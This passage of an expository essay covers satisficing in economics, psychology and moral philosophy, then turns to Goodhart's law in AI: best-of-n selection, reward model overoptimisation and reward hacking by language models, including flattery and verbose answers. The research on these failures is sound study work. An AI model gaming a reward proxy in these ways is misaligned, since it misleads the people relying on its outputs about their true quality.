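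The fixed rule did very well when the threshold was halfway between the best and second-best averages, but only someone who already knew both averages could choose that threshold. It also makes only the best option good enough, so satisficing and maximising then have the same goal. The adjustable version doesn't require knowing the averages, but it has no proven limit on regret, and the evidence for it comes from one type of simulated problem.

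### How people search and stop

Someone's final choice makes it difficult to tell whether they were satisficing, so experimenters have tried to record the search itself. Artinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin, published in 2011, in which each option's value was a sum that participants had to work out. Participants indicated their current favourite throughout, so the researchers could see how it changed. Participants mostly moved from worse options to better ones and stopped once they had found one above a certain level, a pattern that Simon's model described best.

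Participants in such experiments usually miss the best option available but generally choose the best of those they have looked at. With practice, people also learn to stop close to the optimal point. Simon's rule of adjusting to experience seems to work in the laboratory, where the same kind of problem comes up many times and feedback is quick, but someone who sells two houses in a lifetime gets much less practice.

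People simplify harder search problems. Xavier Gabaix and colleagues asked participants to choose among eight options with nine attributes each, and each lookup of an attribute had a cost. The optimal search plan was too complex to compute. Participants behaved as though they looked only one step ahead, checking another attribute if the expected improvement was worth the cost of that check. In the house example, looking one offer ahead gives exactly the right reservation price. In other problems, it can make people stop too early when two pieces of information would be valuable together but neither is worth its cost alone.

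Professionals also use simple rules. In a study of online used-car sales, Florian Artinger and Gigerenzer found that almost all dealers start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sells. Dealers in densely populated areas with more competition cut their prices sooner, which makes sense because they learn sooner that a price is too high. A standard economic model correctly predicted the average price and the spread of prices, but not how dealers changed their prices. The rule also explains why a dealer may ask different prices for two nearly identical cars when one has been on sale longer.

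Taxi drivers are a more disputed case. Colin Camerer and colleagues suggested in 1997 that drivers go home once they have earned a daily target. This would be a mistake if drivers could predict which days would be busy, because they would stop early on the days when an extra hour paid best. Artinger and colleagues later found that hourly earnings are barely predictable, and that most drivers' behaviour fitted a simple rule of stopping after either a fixed income or a fixed number of hours. If a good morning barely predicts a good afternoon, drivers lose much less by stopping at a target than they would if busy days were predictable.

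### Do maximisers do better and feel worse?

Psychologists have also asked whether some people habitually maximise while others satisfice. In 2002 Barry Schwartz and colleagues published a questionnaire in which people rate how strongly they agree with 13 statements, such as that they flick through other television channels while watching a programme, find it hard to choose presents for friends, or have the highest standards for themselves. Across seven samples with 1,747 participants, people who agreed more strongly tended to be less happy, less satisfied with life, and more prone to regret and depression.

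Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz followed this up in 2006 with a study of students from 11 American universities who were looking for their first jobs. Those who scored high on maximising found jobs with starting salaries about 20% higher ($44,515 against $37,085), but were less satisfied with the outcome and felt worse during the search. The paper's title, *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, became a common summary of the subject.

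The house example suggests one way this could happen. A seller who holds out for 190 instead of 180 gets a higher average price (195 against 190) but keeps less after paying for the search (175 against 180). Like the sale price, a salary leaves out the search, which for a job means months of applications and worry. On this reading, the maximisers would not have done better once these were counted. But that can't be the whole explanation, because they were also less pleased with the jobs themselves. They may have kept comparing their jobs with ones they hadn't got, or they may have been harder to please to begin with.

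Other researchers questioned whether people who score high on this questionnaire do better. In 2007, Andrew Parker, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and Baruch Fischhoff found that high scorers reported having made more decisions that turned out badly. Both findings could be right, because starting salary measures success in one search, while Parker and colleagues asked about many kinds of mishap over people's lives. Neither study assigned people to search more or less, and abler or more ambitious students might both search longer and earn more.

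The sharpest dispute is over whether the questionnaire measures the wish to choose the best. People can find it hard to choose a present without wanting the best one, and those who find decisions difficult may be unhappy for other reasons. In 2008, Dalia Diab, Michael Gillespie and Scott Highhouse wrote a new scale that concentrated on the wish to choose the best. Scores on it did not correlate with life satisfaction, and they concluded that the link between maximising and unhappiness might be a product of poor measurement. In the same year, Gergana Nenkov and colleagues separated the original questionnaire into three parts: searching for alternatives, difficulty in deciding, and high standards. The link with unhappiness came mainly from the first two.

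Schwartz did not accept that high standards alone make someone a maximiser. A person can insist on a very good flat and still take the first one that qualifies, which in Simon's terms is satisficing with a high aspiration level. In 2016 Nathan Cheek and Schwartz proposed defining maximising as both aiming to choose the best and searching through alternatives to find it. They left out difficulty in deciding, which could be a cause or a result of maximising. On that definition, the evidence against maximising is mostly evidence against prolonged searching, and it doesn't show whether searching makes people unhappy or unhappy people find it harder to stop.

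## Whether it can be rational to refuse something better

Simon's house seller, who accepts a good enough bid, gives up only the chance of a better one later. If bids of $16,000 and $25,000 arrived together, the seller would presumably take the larger one, just as a firm in Simon's theory takes the best option it knows of. Philosophers generally accept that it can be rational to stop searching, because searching takes time and effort. They disagree about whether it can be rational to decline something better that one knows about and could have without giving anything up.

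The philosopher Michael Slote defended people who turn down something better in the 1980s. In one of his examples, someone sitting at a desk in the afternoon after a good lunch isn't hungry but would enjoy a snack. A fridge beside them is full of free snacks, and they aren't dieting or too busy to eat, but they don't take one because they are content as they are. In a fairy-tale example, a man with a single wish asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life, although he could just as easily have asked for far more. In a third, a house seller accepts the first good price even though waiting a few days for a higher one would involve no cost or risk.

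In each case, the option the person turns down has to be better by their own standards. If the snack would make them feel heavy, or great wealth would bring the family trouble, they have simply chosen what is best for them.

### Pettit's reply

Pettit and Slote (1984), in *Satisficing consequentialism*, took opposite sides on this question. Pettit agreed that there can be good, if inconclusive, reasons for a policy of settling for enough. Slote had given one such reason, that people who try to get the most out of every situation suffer worries that more casual people avoid. But Pettit held that without such a reason, the policy is irrational for anyone.

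In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) considers a seller who receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same moment, finds both satisfactory, and prefers the larger. He argues that the seller can't justify taking $200,000 by saying that it is satisfactory, because $210,000 is satisfactory too. Whatever makes the larger offer better is a reason to take it, and nothing favours the smaller one.

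Schmidtz also doubts that Slote's house seller is good evidence. In a real housing market, turning down a good offer is risky, and our sense that the seller is sensible comes from experience of real markets. Slote can't assume that our judgement would stay the same if he removed the risk from the example.

### Stopping in one area for the sake of another

Schmidtz still thinks settling for enough is a large part of a rational life. He distinguishes between optimising one part of life, such as a career or a home ("local" optimising), and optimising life as a whole ("global" optimising). Someone who wants their whole life to go as well as possible will often settle for enough in one part of it, because their time and attention are worth more elsewhere.

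A commuter who is late for a train grabs the first blouse she finds, which is green with orange polka dots. Her choice would be hard to explain if clothes were all that mattered, but it makes sense because choosing carefully would have made her miss the train. Someone who moved every month to a slightly better house would always be paying moving costs and never have time to enjoy the new house. To get anything out of a house, a job or a marriage, people have to stop looking for a better one for a while.

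Modest ambitions can be rational. Slote describes a woman who wants to be a really fine lawyer, like her mother, but doesn't want to be as good as she can be. Schmidtz suggests several explanations: she may want time for her children, she may find her mother's example easier to follow than an abstract ideal, or she may see that goal as a step towards something higher.

Michael Byron reached a similar view in 1998. He accepted taking less of one good to get the most of another, but thought it incoherent to want the most of something and then, for no further reason, choose a means that yields less of it.

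These arguments explain a lot of ordinary behaviour, but they don't support Slote's original claim. If the lawyer stops at her mother's level because her children matter more, she has chosen the better life overall.

### Two ways of choosing less

Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, describes two people who knowingly choose less than they could have. Mary wants as much of a good as she can get, but gives some up because of a competing consideration, such as someone's rights or a special duty to her family. Suzy only ever wanted enough, for its own sake, and takes the lesser option because it gives her that. Tucker calls Mary's choice motivated and Suzy's unmotivated. Suzy has a reason for her choice, but it doesn't compete with the reason for choosing the better option.

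Nearly all defences of satisficing are defences of people like Mary. Tucker now thinks this is true even of Slote's, having earlier thought that Slote was defending people like Suzy. Slote says a moderate person always has some reason to take the better option, but can set that reason aside because they don't need more. Tucker reads this lack of need as a competing consideration.

The usual argument against Suzy has two premises:

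1. If one option is better than another, there is some reason to choose it.
2. If there is some reason to choose an option, a person may turn it down only because of a competing consideration.

Tucker accepts the first premise and rejects the second, because he thinks that some reasons allow a choice without requiring it. The pain of an operation requires a person to refuse it unless something outweighs the pain, such as the operation saving their life. The pleasure of a snack may make eating it sensible without requiring it, so someone who leaves the snack doesn't need an excuse. On the view Tucker sets out, people are required to take improvements until they are well off, unless they have competing reasons. Beyond that level, they may take or leave further improvements.

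Suppose a genie offers Suzy a life with 9,000,000 units of well-being or one with 9,000,001. If 9,000,000 is enough for her to be well off, she can rationally choose either. Choosing the smaller amount is coherent, contrary to what Byron's argument would suggest, because she never aimed for the most well-being she could get.

Tucker concludes that neither side has a good argument, because Suzy's critics assume the second premise without defending it, and that premise is very close to what they are trying to prove. He doesn't claim to have shown that Suzy is rational.

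However, the view applies no matter how much better the rejected option is, so it also allows Suzy to choose 9 million units over 90 million. It covers giving things up as well as turning them down, so if she already had 90 million units, she could swap them for 9 million for no further reason. Slote's examples don't prepare us for these cases, since leaving a free snack in the fridge seems reasonable partly because so little is at stake.

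### Greenspan's thresholds

Patricia Greenspan's 2009 defence of thresholds avoids the last of these problems because it depends on what a person already has. Suppose someone planning a holiday can spend a week in Rome or on the Riviera, and thinks Rome would be better. Greenspan agrees that they must choose Rome. But if they are already happily settled on the Riviera when they get the chance to move, they may stay, even if they accept that moving would improve the holiday. Once someone has reached an adequate level, going further is allowed but not required. They may therefore keep a good thing, but the argument does not permit them to trade it for a worse one.

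*We Are Optimizers*, a paper critical of satisficing, argues that staying may be the best choice after all. Suppose a day in Rome is worth 12 units and a day on the Riviera 10, with seven days left. Moving takes one day and costs 2 units in hassle:

6 × 12 − 2 = 70 = 7 × 10.

Staying is exactly as good as moving. This changes Greenspan's example, since she meant Rome to be better even after counting the hassle. But it may explain why her example is so persuasive. With 14 days left, moving would bring 154 units and staying 140, so refusing to move seems less obviously sensible.

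The same paper makes a more general objection. Any good reason for choosing the lesser option must point to something valuable about it. Either that value makes up the whole difference, in which case the "lesser" option is at least as good as the other, or the choice still needs another reason. This restates the second premise, so it won't persuade anyone who agrees with Tucker that some reasons permit a choice without requiring it.

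In a 2008 review of a collection of essays on the subject, the philosopher Alan Goldman agreed that settling for less can serve a wider aim, but wrote that this was "no longer philosophical news". The stronger claim, that settling can be rational even when it serves no wider aim, seemed to him clearly false. That judgement now looks too confident, because the main objections to the stronger claim rely on a premise that its defenders can reject. Still, nobody has given a convincing positive argument for that claim, and thresholds that serve a wider aim can be justified without one.

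### When there is no best option

In some decisions, every option is worse than some other option. The philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal with a bottle of "EverBetter Wine", which improves so quickly that drinking it tomorrow is always better than drinking it today. An immortal who always waits for this reason will never drink it.

Schmidtz's answer is to choose some day, such as New Year's Eve, and drink the wine then. The drinker can't justify choosing that day over the next, but picking a day is still the best decision available, because the only alternative is to wait for ever.

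Roy Sorensen argues that if there is no best option, any choice must be irrational, since the person could always have done better. Tucker, in *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, replies that a better option isn't always a more rational choice. If a genie offers any amount of well-being, naming some very high number is a good way to pursue as much as possible, and it is certainly better than turning the genie down. These cases interest Tucker because some arguments against the existence of God assume that God would create the best possible world, but if there is a better world than any given one, there is no best world to create.

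It matters in practice whether the improvements have a ceiling. Suppose the wine is worth 100 − 100/n on day n, so that it is worth 90 on day 10, 99 on day 100 and 99.9 on day 1,000. There is still no best day, but someone who drinks it on day 100 gives up less than 1 by not waiting longer. If the wine is instead worth n on day n, they could always have gained another million by waiting another million days. There is then no good stopping point based on the wine's value alone, and they have to choose one for other reasons, perhaps to fit their other plans.

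These cases show that a rational person sometimes has to accept a threshold, but they don't help Suzy. Tucker counts the lack of a best option as a competing consideration, so the wine drinker is like Mary. Schmidtz thinks something similar happens in real life when ideals conflict. A person torn between pacifism and patriotism may find that each choice is best by one ideal and worst by the other, and then has to decide without a best option.

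### Doing enough good

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends on its results, and in its usual form it requires the act with the best results. This makes it wrong to go to the cinema if the time or money could do more good elsewhere. In 1984 Slote proposed a less demanding version, satisficing consequentialism, in which an act is right if its results are good enough. "Good enough" could mean a fixed level, such as 50 units of well-being, or a share of the best available result, such as 90%.

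Both versions permit some terrible acts. If the fixed level is 50 and doing nothing would lead to a result of 80, someone may step in and reduce it to 50 for no reason. Ben Bradley called this the gratuitous prevention of goodness in 2006. Tim Mulgan had already given an example in which a runaway trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. A bystander can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag into its path, or by shooting a man, Bob, so his body falls onto the track. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills one, which is about 90% as good as using the sandbag, so a 90% rule permits it.

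A defender of maximising can at least say that any killing the theory allows leads to the best result, but here the satisficer allows a killing even though another option was better by satisficing's own standard.

### Limiting effort instead of results

Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, tries to avoid this by limiting how much effort morality can demand. People must do at least as much good as they can with a certain amount of willpower, the effort ceiling. If they choose to exert more than that, they must do as much good as that greater effort allows. With a ceiling of 3, the rule works like this:

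| Option | Willpower needed | Good done | Permitted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | No, A does more within the ceiling |
| A | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 15 | No, C does more for the same effort |
| C | 5 | 40 | Yes |
| D | 5.1 | 400 | Yes |

The rule answers Bradley, because nobody may choose a worse result unless every better one would take more effort than they have to make.

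Chappell measures the burden by willpower because he thinks that difficulty matters more than the size of the loss. It is usually much harder to give away part of your savings than to leave the same donation in place after waking up to find that you set it up while sleepwalking, even though you lose the same amount. Taking up exercise can also be hard for someone who would benefit from it. And if we measured burdens by loss, it would be hard to explain why a morality that makes the rich give is "too demanding", when the poor lose far more under one that lets the rich keep their money. Case, in *Rethinking Demandingness*, rejects the starting point of this debate and argues that satisficing consequentialism is no less demanding than the maximising kind.

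Chappell's ceiling varies from person to person. It is the effort someone would need to make to show adequate concern for others, and we could fairly blame them for falling short. A selfish person therefore has a higher ceiling than a kind one, and can't use selfishness as an excuse.

The objection Chappell regards as most serious is that the rule seems to forbid training for a marathon, because the willpower it takes could have done more good elsewhere. Chappell tentatively replies that never spending effort on personal projects would itself be extremely hard to keep up, but accepts that anyone who would find this easy ought to do it.

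### Slater's counterexamples

Slater's objection in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* concerns options like C and D in the table. D takes only slightly more effort than C and does ten times as much good, yet the rule permits C. Chappell says such a choice should never be permissible, and can often rule it out by raising the ceiling. We would blame a bystander who couldn't be bothered to push the sandbag, so the bystander is required to make that much effort.

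Chappell's rule fails when helping at all is more than morality can require. In a case from Joe Horton, two children are about to be crushed in a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one child and lose both your arms, or save both children and lose both your arms. Doing nothing seems permissible, but saving only one does not, and Chappell's rule gives the same result because saving both takes no more effort than saving one. Slater then supposes that the second child has a cold you would catch, which makes saving both very slightly harder. The rule now permits you to save one child and leave the other to die. It would also permit murder in similar cases where killing someone is slightly easier than a better way of helping.

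Slater had earlier argued that the rule can also be too strict. Suppose you don't have to take your mother out at all. If you do, the rule forbids choosing your favourite restaurant over hers if hers would make the two of you slightly happier overall for the same effort.

Slater also considers several repairs, one of which would require people to do the most good they can at roughly the same level of effort. Suppose that any donation from £50 to £99 feels about equally hard but £100 feels harder, and that £50 saves one child and £100 saves two. Under this rule, giving £50 is wrong but giving £99 is acceptable, even though it saves only one child and buys some toys. If people also have to keep checking the next level of effort, a series of small steps can lead to enormous demands.

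Another repair would forbid passing up an option only if it is significantly better and similarly difficult. If "significantly" means by a large proportion, then with 1,000 people on the trolley, Bob's death is too small a share of the total to count as significant. If it means by a fixed amount, such as one life, then a donor who could save another life for a few more dollars must keep giving, while someone who gives only the minimum has done enough.

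### Judging good done against burden

*When Enough Is Not Enough* proposes a threshold for the ratio of good to burden, rather than for either alone. In the table, C brings 8 units of good per unit of effort and D about 78, so a minimum ratio of 10 would permit D and forbid C.

Dividing total good by total effort, though, ranks easy acts too highly. A trivial favour that takes 0.1 units of effort and does 5 units of good has a ratio of 50. The ratio can also favour killing Bob. If shooting him takes 4 units of effort and saves nine lives on balance, while pushing the sandbag takes 5 and saves ten, shooting him has the higher ratio (2.25 against 2).

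Slater considers a rule that works better, which compares the extra good with the extra effort. Going from C to D brings 360 more units of good for 0.1 more effort, so the rule would require anyone prepared to do C to do D instead. It would also require saving both children despite the cold. It could still let a donor support a charity that means a lot to them if a more effective one did only slightly more good and was much harder for them to give to.

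Slater objects to this version with a case in which the sandbag and the gun are at the ends of two different paths. The bystander would lose her legs by taking either path, so the rule allows her to do nothing. But she hates Bob so much that taking the path to the sandbag would need vastly more willpower than taking the path to the gun. The extra good per unit of effort is then low, so the rule also lets her kill him. Measuring effort by what a typical person would find hard avoids this result, but it gives up Chappell's reason for using willpower, which was to account for how hard an act is for the person who has to do it.

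Chappell says the ceiling rises far enough for people to overcome any malice. But if it rose that far here, the bystander would have to lose her legs to reach the sandbag, while someone who didn't hate Bob could stay where they were.

Bradley's objection therefore defeats the versions that set a threshold for results, but not the one based on effort. Slater's cases count against the effort-based version, and comparing extra good with extra effort answers all of them except those that depend on a strange or hateful motive. A separate ban on killing would protect Bob, though whether an act is right would then no longer depend on its results alone. Even with that ban, a rescuer who loathed the second child in the collapsing building would still be allowed to save only the first, because leaving a child behind isn't killing it and saving both would take far more willpower.

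## How pushing a metric harder can damage the goal behind it

People who rely on a proxy know only how each option scores, whereas the bystanders in Slater's cases know what each option would achieve. The highest-scoring option may therefore be a poor choice, and searching harder for high scores sometimes makes this more likely. Extra effort then does damage even when the effort itself is no burden.

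The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, while writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is broader. Neither version explains why the collapse happens or how much pressure it takes.

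*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, lists four mechanisms by which pursuing a metric can fail the goal behind it, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. Its example of "regressional" Goodhart is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is only part of ability, so the recruits will tend to be less exceptional as players than they are in height. The same example can be extended to the other three. If the team searches the whole world for the tallest person, it may find someone whose height comes from a hormonal disorder that damages the joints. This is "extremal" Goodhart, because the usual link between height and ability no longer holds at that extreme. Thick-soled shoes would raise everyone's measured height without improving their play. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes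 this "causal" kind as intervening on a proxy that doesn't itself affect the goal. In "adversarial" Goodhart, players who know the rule may cheat on the measurement.

### Picking the top scorer

Suppose a program usually produces a good or middling output, but once in 50 tries it produces a bad one that the scoring system overrates.

| Output | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
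| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Middling | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Best-of-n selection is a common way of getting better answers from a language model. A user draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger n means more optimisation pressure.

The user ends up with the bad output if it appears at all, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98^n. They end up with the middling one only if every draw is middling, which has a probability of 0.49^n. Otherwise they get the good one. The expected quality is therefore

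0.4(1 − 0.98^n) + 0.6(0.49^n) + 0.9(0.98^n − 0.49^n) = 0.4 + 0.5(0.98^n) − 0.3(0.49^n).

| Draws (n) | Average score of the pick | Average quality of the pick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The first few draws help because they nearly rule out a middling pick. After that, more draws mainly give the bad output more chances to appear. By n = 20 the pick is slightly worse than a random output, but its average score has risen at every step, so a user who watched only the scores would have no reason to stop at four.

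The proxy is decent by ordinary standards, with a correlation of 0.88 with true quality across the program's normal outputs. Its largest error is underrating the good output by 0.28, but that error does no harm on its own. The damage comes from scoring the bad output 0.02 above the good one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the related point that adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because the ranking stays the same.

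Wahi works through a similar example with five outputs. When the scorer overrates rare, poor outputs, best-of-n selection first raises quality from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. When the scorer's largest error is on the most common output instead, quality falls from the start and is highest with no selection.

### Which tail is heavier

A candidate's score can be written as M = G + ξ, where G is its true quality and ξ (xi) is the scorer's error. A very high score can come from very high quality or a very large error, and the result of a hard search depends on which is more common at the extreme. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

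Suppose first that quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero. A candidate with score m then has an expected quality of

m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Half the score is error, but a higher score still means higher expected quality, so more searching always helps.

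Selecting by an imperfect score can be very wasteful, though. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) prove in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* that in this bell-curve model the gain from selection is proportional to the correlation between score and quality. A scorer with a correlation of 0.5 gets half the gain of a perfect scorer from the same number of candidates. It needs nearly 3,000 candidates to match a perfect scorer choosing from 16.

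Suppose quality still follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but one candidate in 10,000 has an error above 5. True quality above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million candidates, so most candidates that score well above 5 do so because of error, and their quality is close to average. A user who searches long enough to find them loses most of the quality that a shorter search had gained.

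*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that bell-curve errors produce only a weak effect. But if the errors follow a power law, with a heavier tail than the goal's, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scorers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes the opposite, "benign" case, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation remains useful. Picking start-ups by a rough estimate of their prospects might be an example, since a few end up worth thousands of times as much as a typical one.

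Scoring errors unrelated to quality can make a search useless, but they can't make the average pick worse than a random draw, because improving a candidate never lowers its chance of selection. In the three-output example, the pick becomes worse than random because the scorer specifically overrates the worst output.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since errors can grow in every respect that the objective leaves out. It adds that nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure the tail of the errors or locate the breaking point in advance. It concludes that developers need to limit optimisation. But the theorems cover particular families of distributions, so calling the harmful case the default is a judgement. Developers also can't be sure that a given limit lies below a breaking point they can't locate, though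 a lower limit is more likely to.

### Taking resources from what nobody measures

A proxy can also do harm without any measurement error, if it leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. Space and users' attention are limited, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. Community well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement.

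The starting point below is invented, and I assume that no amount can fall below zero.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system first corrects a real imbalance, since revenue and engagement were too low. It then continues past the best point because its reward does not measure the loss. The last step raises the proxy by about 0.14 but lowers true value by nearly 1.9.

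Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such an optimiser settles on a final state, it pushes the omitted attributes down to their minimum. They also show that the result can be arbitrarily bad if that minimum is low enough and true value cannot stay above a given level while some attribute is pushed to an unlimited extreme. Diminishing returns can create this second condition, because further gains in the measured attributes eventually fail to make up for the losses elsewhere. By contrast, if revenue could always replace well-being one for one, and people valued the two equally, trading well-being for revenue would leave true value unchanged.

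### The first careful measurements

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Its predictions are a proxy for quality. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list long-winded answers and flattery among the typical results of optimising too hard against such a proxy.

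In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this develops as optimisation pressure increases. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

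The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection it followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Distance grows slowly with the number of candidates, so the decline is slow too. If the peak came at 19 candidates, for example, the gain would disappear completely only at about 8,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for high scores, gave a curve of a different shape that also rose and fell.

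Larger reward models and more training data made the problem less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the language model for moving away from that behaviour, which in their setting had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

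According to the bell-curve formula, independent bell-curve errors alone could not have made the gold score fall. Either the errors had a different distribution or another mechanism was at work. Because the gold standard was itself a model, the experiment could not detect faults that people would have noticed but the gold model missed.

### Following a wall in the wrong direction

A person who wants to go north follows an instruction to go north-east. At first this works, since every step takes them further north. Then they reach a long wall that runs slightly south of east. Following the wall still takes them a little further in the north-east direction, but it now takes them south.

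*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains over-optimisation roughly as follows. Each way an agent could behave is a point in a many-sided shape, located by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Each reward function corresponds to a direction through the shape. If the proxy reward's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, moving along it from inside the shape improves both rewards. At the boundary, the agent has to turn and follow a face of the shape, and true reward may fall from there on. Each further turn brings less proxy reward per step and a greater risk that the new direction lowers true reward.

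Karwowski and colleagues looked for this effect in small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, where they could calculate the true reward. They generated random pairs of true and proxy rewards and optimised the proxy increasingly hard. True reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. This shows that optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always make true reward fall, but because the pairs were random, the figure doesn't estimate how often a fall would happen with rewards that people design.

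The geometry also provides a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward's direction is at most θ (theta) degrees from the proxy's. A move at φ (phi) degrees from the proxy's direction could reduce true reward if φ + θ is more than 90. If moving straight along the proxy's direction gains 1 unit of proxy reward per step, the agent should therefore stop as soon as its gain per step drops below sin θ. In the walking example, θ is 45 degrees and sin θ is about 0.71. If the wall runs 20 degrees south of east, following it gains only 0.42 per step, so the walker should stop on reaching it.

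In the experiments this rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. It gives up this much because it guards against every possible true direction within the angle. Someone who wanted to go due east, which is also 45 degrees from north-east, would have gained by following the wall, but the rule stops them as well. Less reward is lost when the proxy is close to the goal. If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds and the agent may do as badly as one with no rule. The designer therefore has to estimate how wrong the proxy could be instead of choosing a stopping point.

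### Whether there is a single best stopping point

If quality rises and then falls only once, a designer who can measure it occasionally can find the peak fairly easily. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that expected true quality changes direction at most once as the pressure increases, for best-of-n and related methods. Quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. In the last case, they call the peak the "hacking threshold".

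The theorem as stated covers any bounded measure of true quality, which is too general. A counterexample adds a fourth output to the earlier example, with a probability of one in 100,000, a quality of 1 and the highest proxy score. Average quality still peaks at 0.84 after four draws and drops to about 0.40 by 500, but it then climbs again as the excellent output becomes likely to appear, reaching about 0.78 at 100,000 draws. Average quality does change direction at most once as draws increase if quality, plotted against the proxy score, also changes direction at most once. That may be a reasonable assumption for many scorers, but it needs to be checked.

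Khalaf and colleagues also give a method for finding the threshold from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It can set the number of candidates or soften the choice, so that the top scorer is the most likely pick but not a certain one. In a test with 60,000 responses, they made the proxy wrong about only the top 5%. Softening the choice by the right amount then improved true quality by about 10% over always taking the top scorer, starting at around 50 candidates. In some other runs, the proxy conflicted with true quality throughout, and the best policy was not to optimise at all.

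The method needs real evidence of quality, because people can't tell from the proxy when to stop. Wahi notes that quality may start to fall before the score levels off, so waiting for the score to stop rising can mean stopping too late.

### A weak checker and a sound one

Reddy M and Karmakar compared two ways of choosing computer programs across 60 tasks. Each task was to find a short program that reproduced the behaviour of a hidden one. The sound checker ran each candidate on eight inputs and counted the correct results. The learned checker, trained on 1,000 labelled examples per task, predicted success without running the candidate, using simple features such as how often each instruction appeared.

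A single random candidate program got about 8% of the results right. With the sound checker, success rose steadily to 83% at 2,048 candidates. The learned checker's picks improved up to about 512 candidates and then got worse, falling to 10% at 2,048, hardly better than a single random candidate.

A larger replication, with about ten billion possible programs, gave a less dramatic result. The weak checker's picks levelled off at around 19% and showed no significant decline up to 4,096 candidates. A stronger learned checker's picks rose from about 6% to 36% and were still improving at that point. A rule to stop at 512 candidates, based on the first experiment, would therefore have missed further gains from the stronger checker.

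Reddy M and Karmakar also had two language models judge Python code without running it. They compared the quality of each judge's picks with the best available. The weaker judge achieved 84% of the best possible quality when choosing between two candidates, but 73% when choosing among 32. The stronger judge fell from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Improving the metric instead of stopping

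Stopping at four draws in the three-output example gives an average quality of 0.84. Lowering the bad output's score from 0.64 to 0.61 works better because the good output then ranks first. Average quality rises to 0.88 at four draws and 0.90 at 50, and further draws don't reduce it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) discusses both limiting optimisation and learning a better objective from people as responses to a faulty objective.

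The correction has to change the ranking. Reddy M and Karmakar point out that the same candidates win if a recalibration makes scores more accurate on average but keeps them in the same order.

Where people look for errors also matters. If the user checks 50 ordinary outputs, an average of one will be bad, and there is a 36% chance that none will be. Among 50 winners chosen at n = 50, about 32 will be bad. In the small programming experiment, 150 labels on programs that the checker had selected improved it more than 1,500 labels on random ones. The advantage did not carry over to real Python code, and Reddy M and Karmakar don't yet know why. The checker's weakness doesn't seem to be the reason, because in the artificial tasks even a nearly incompetent checker gained more from labels on its own selections. They suspect, but haven't tested, that such labels correct the scores of the selected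 programs while making the overall ranking worse.

Reddy M and Karmakar then tested correction during training. They trained a small language model for 400 steps to write Python, using four sources of reward, and ran real tests on everything it wrote to measure its performance.

| Source of reward | Best test result during training | Test result at the end |
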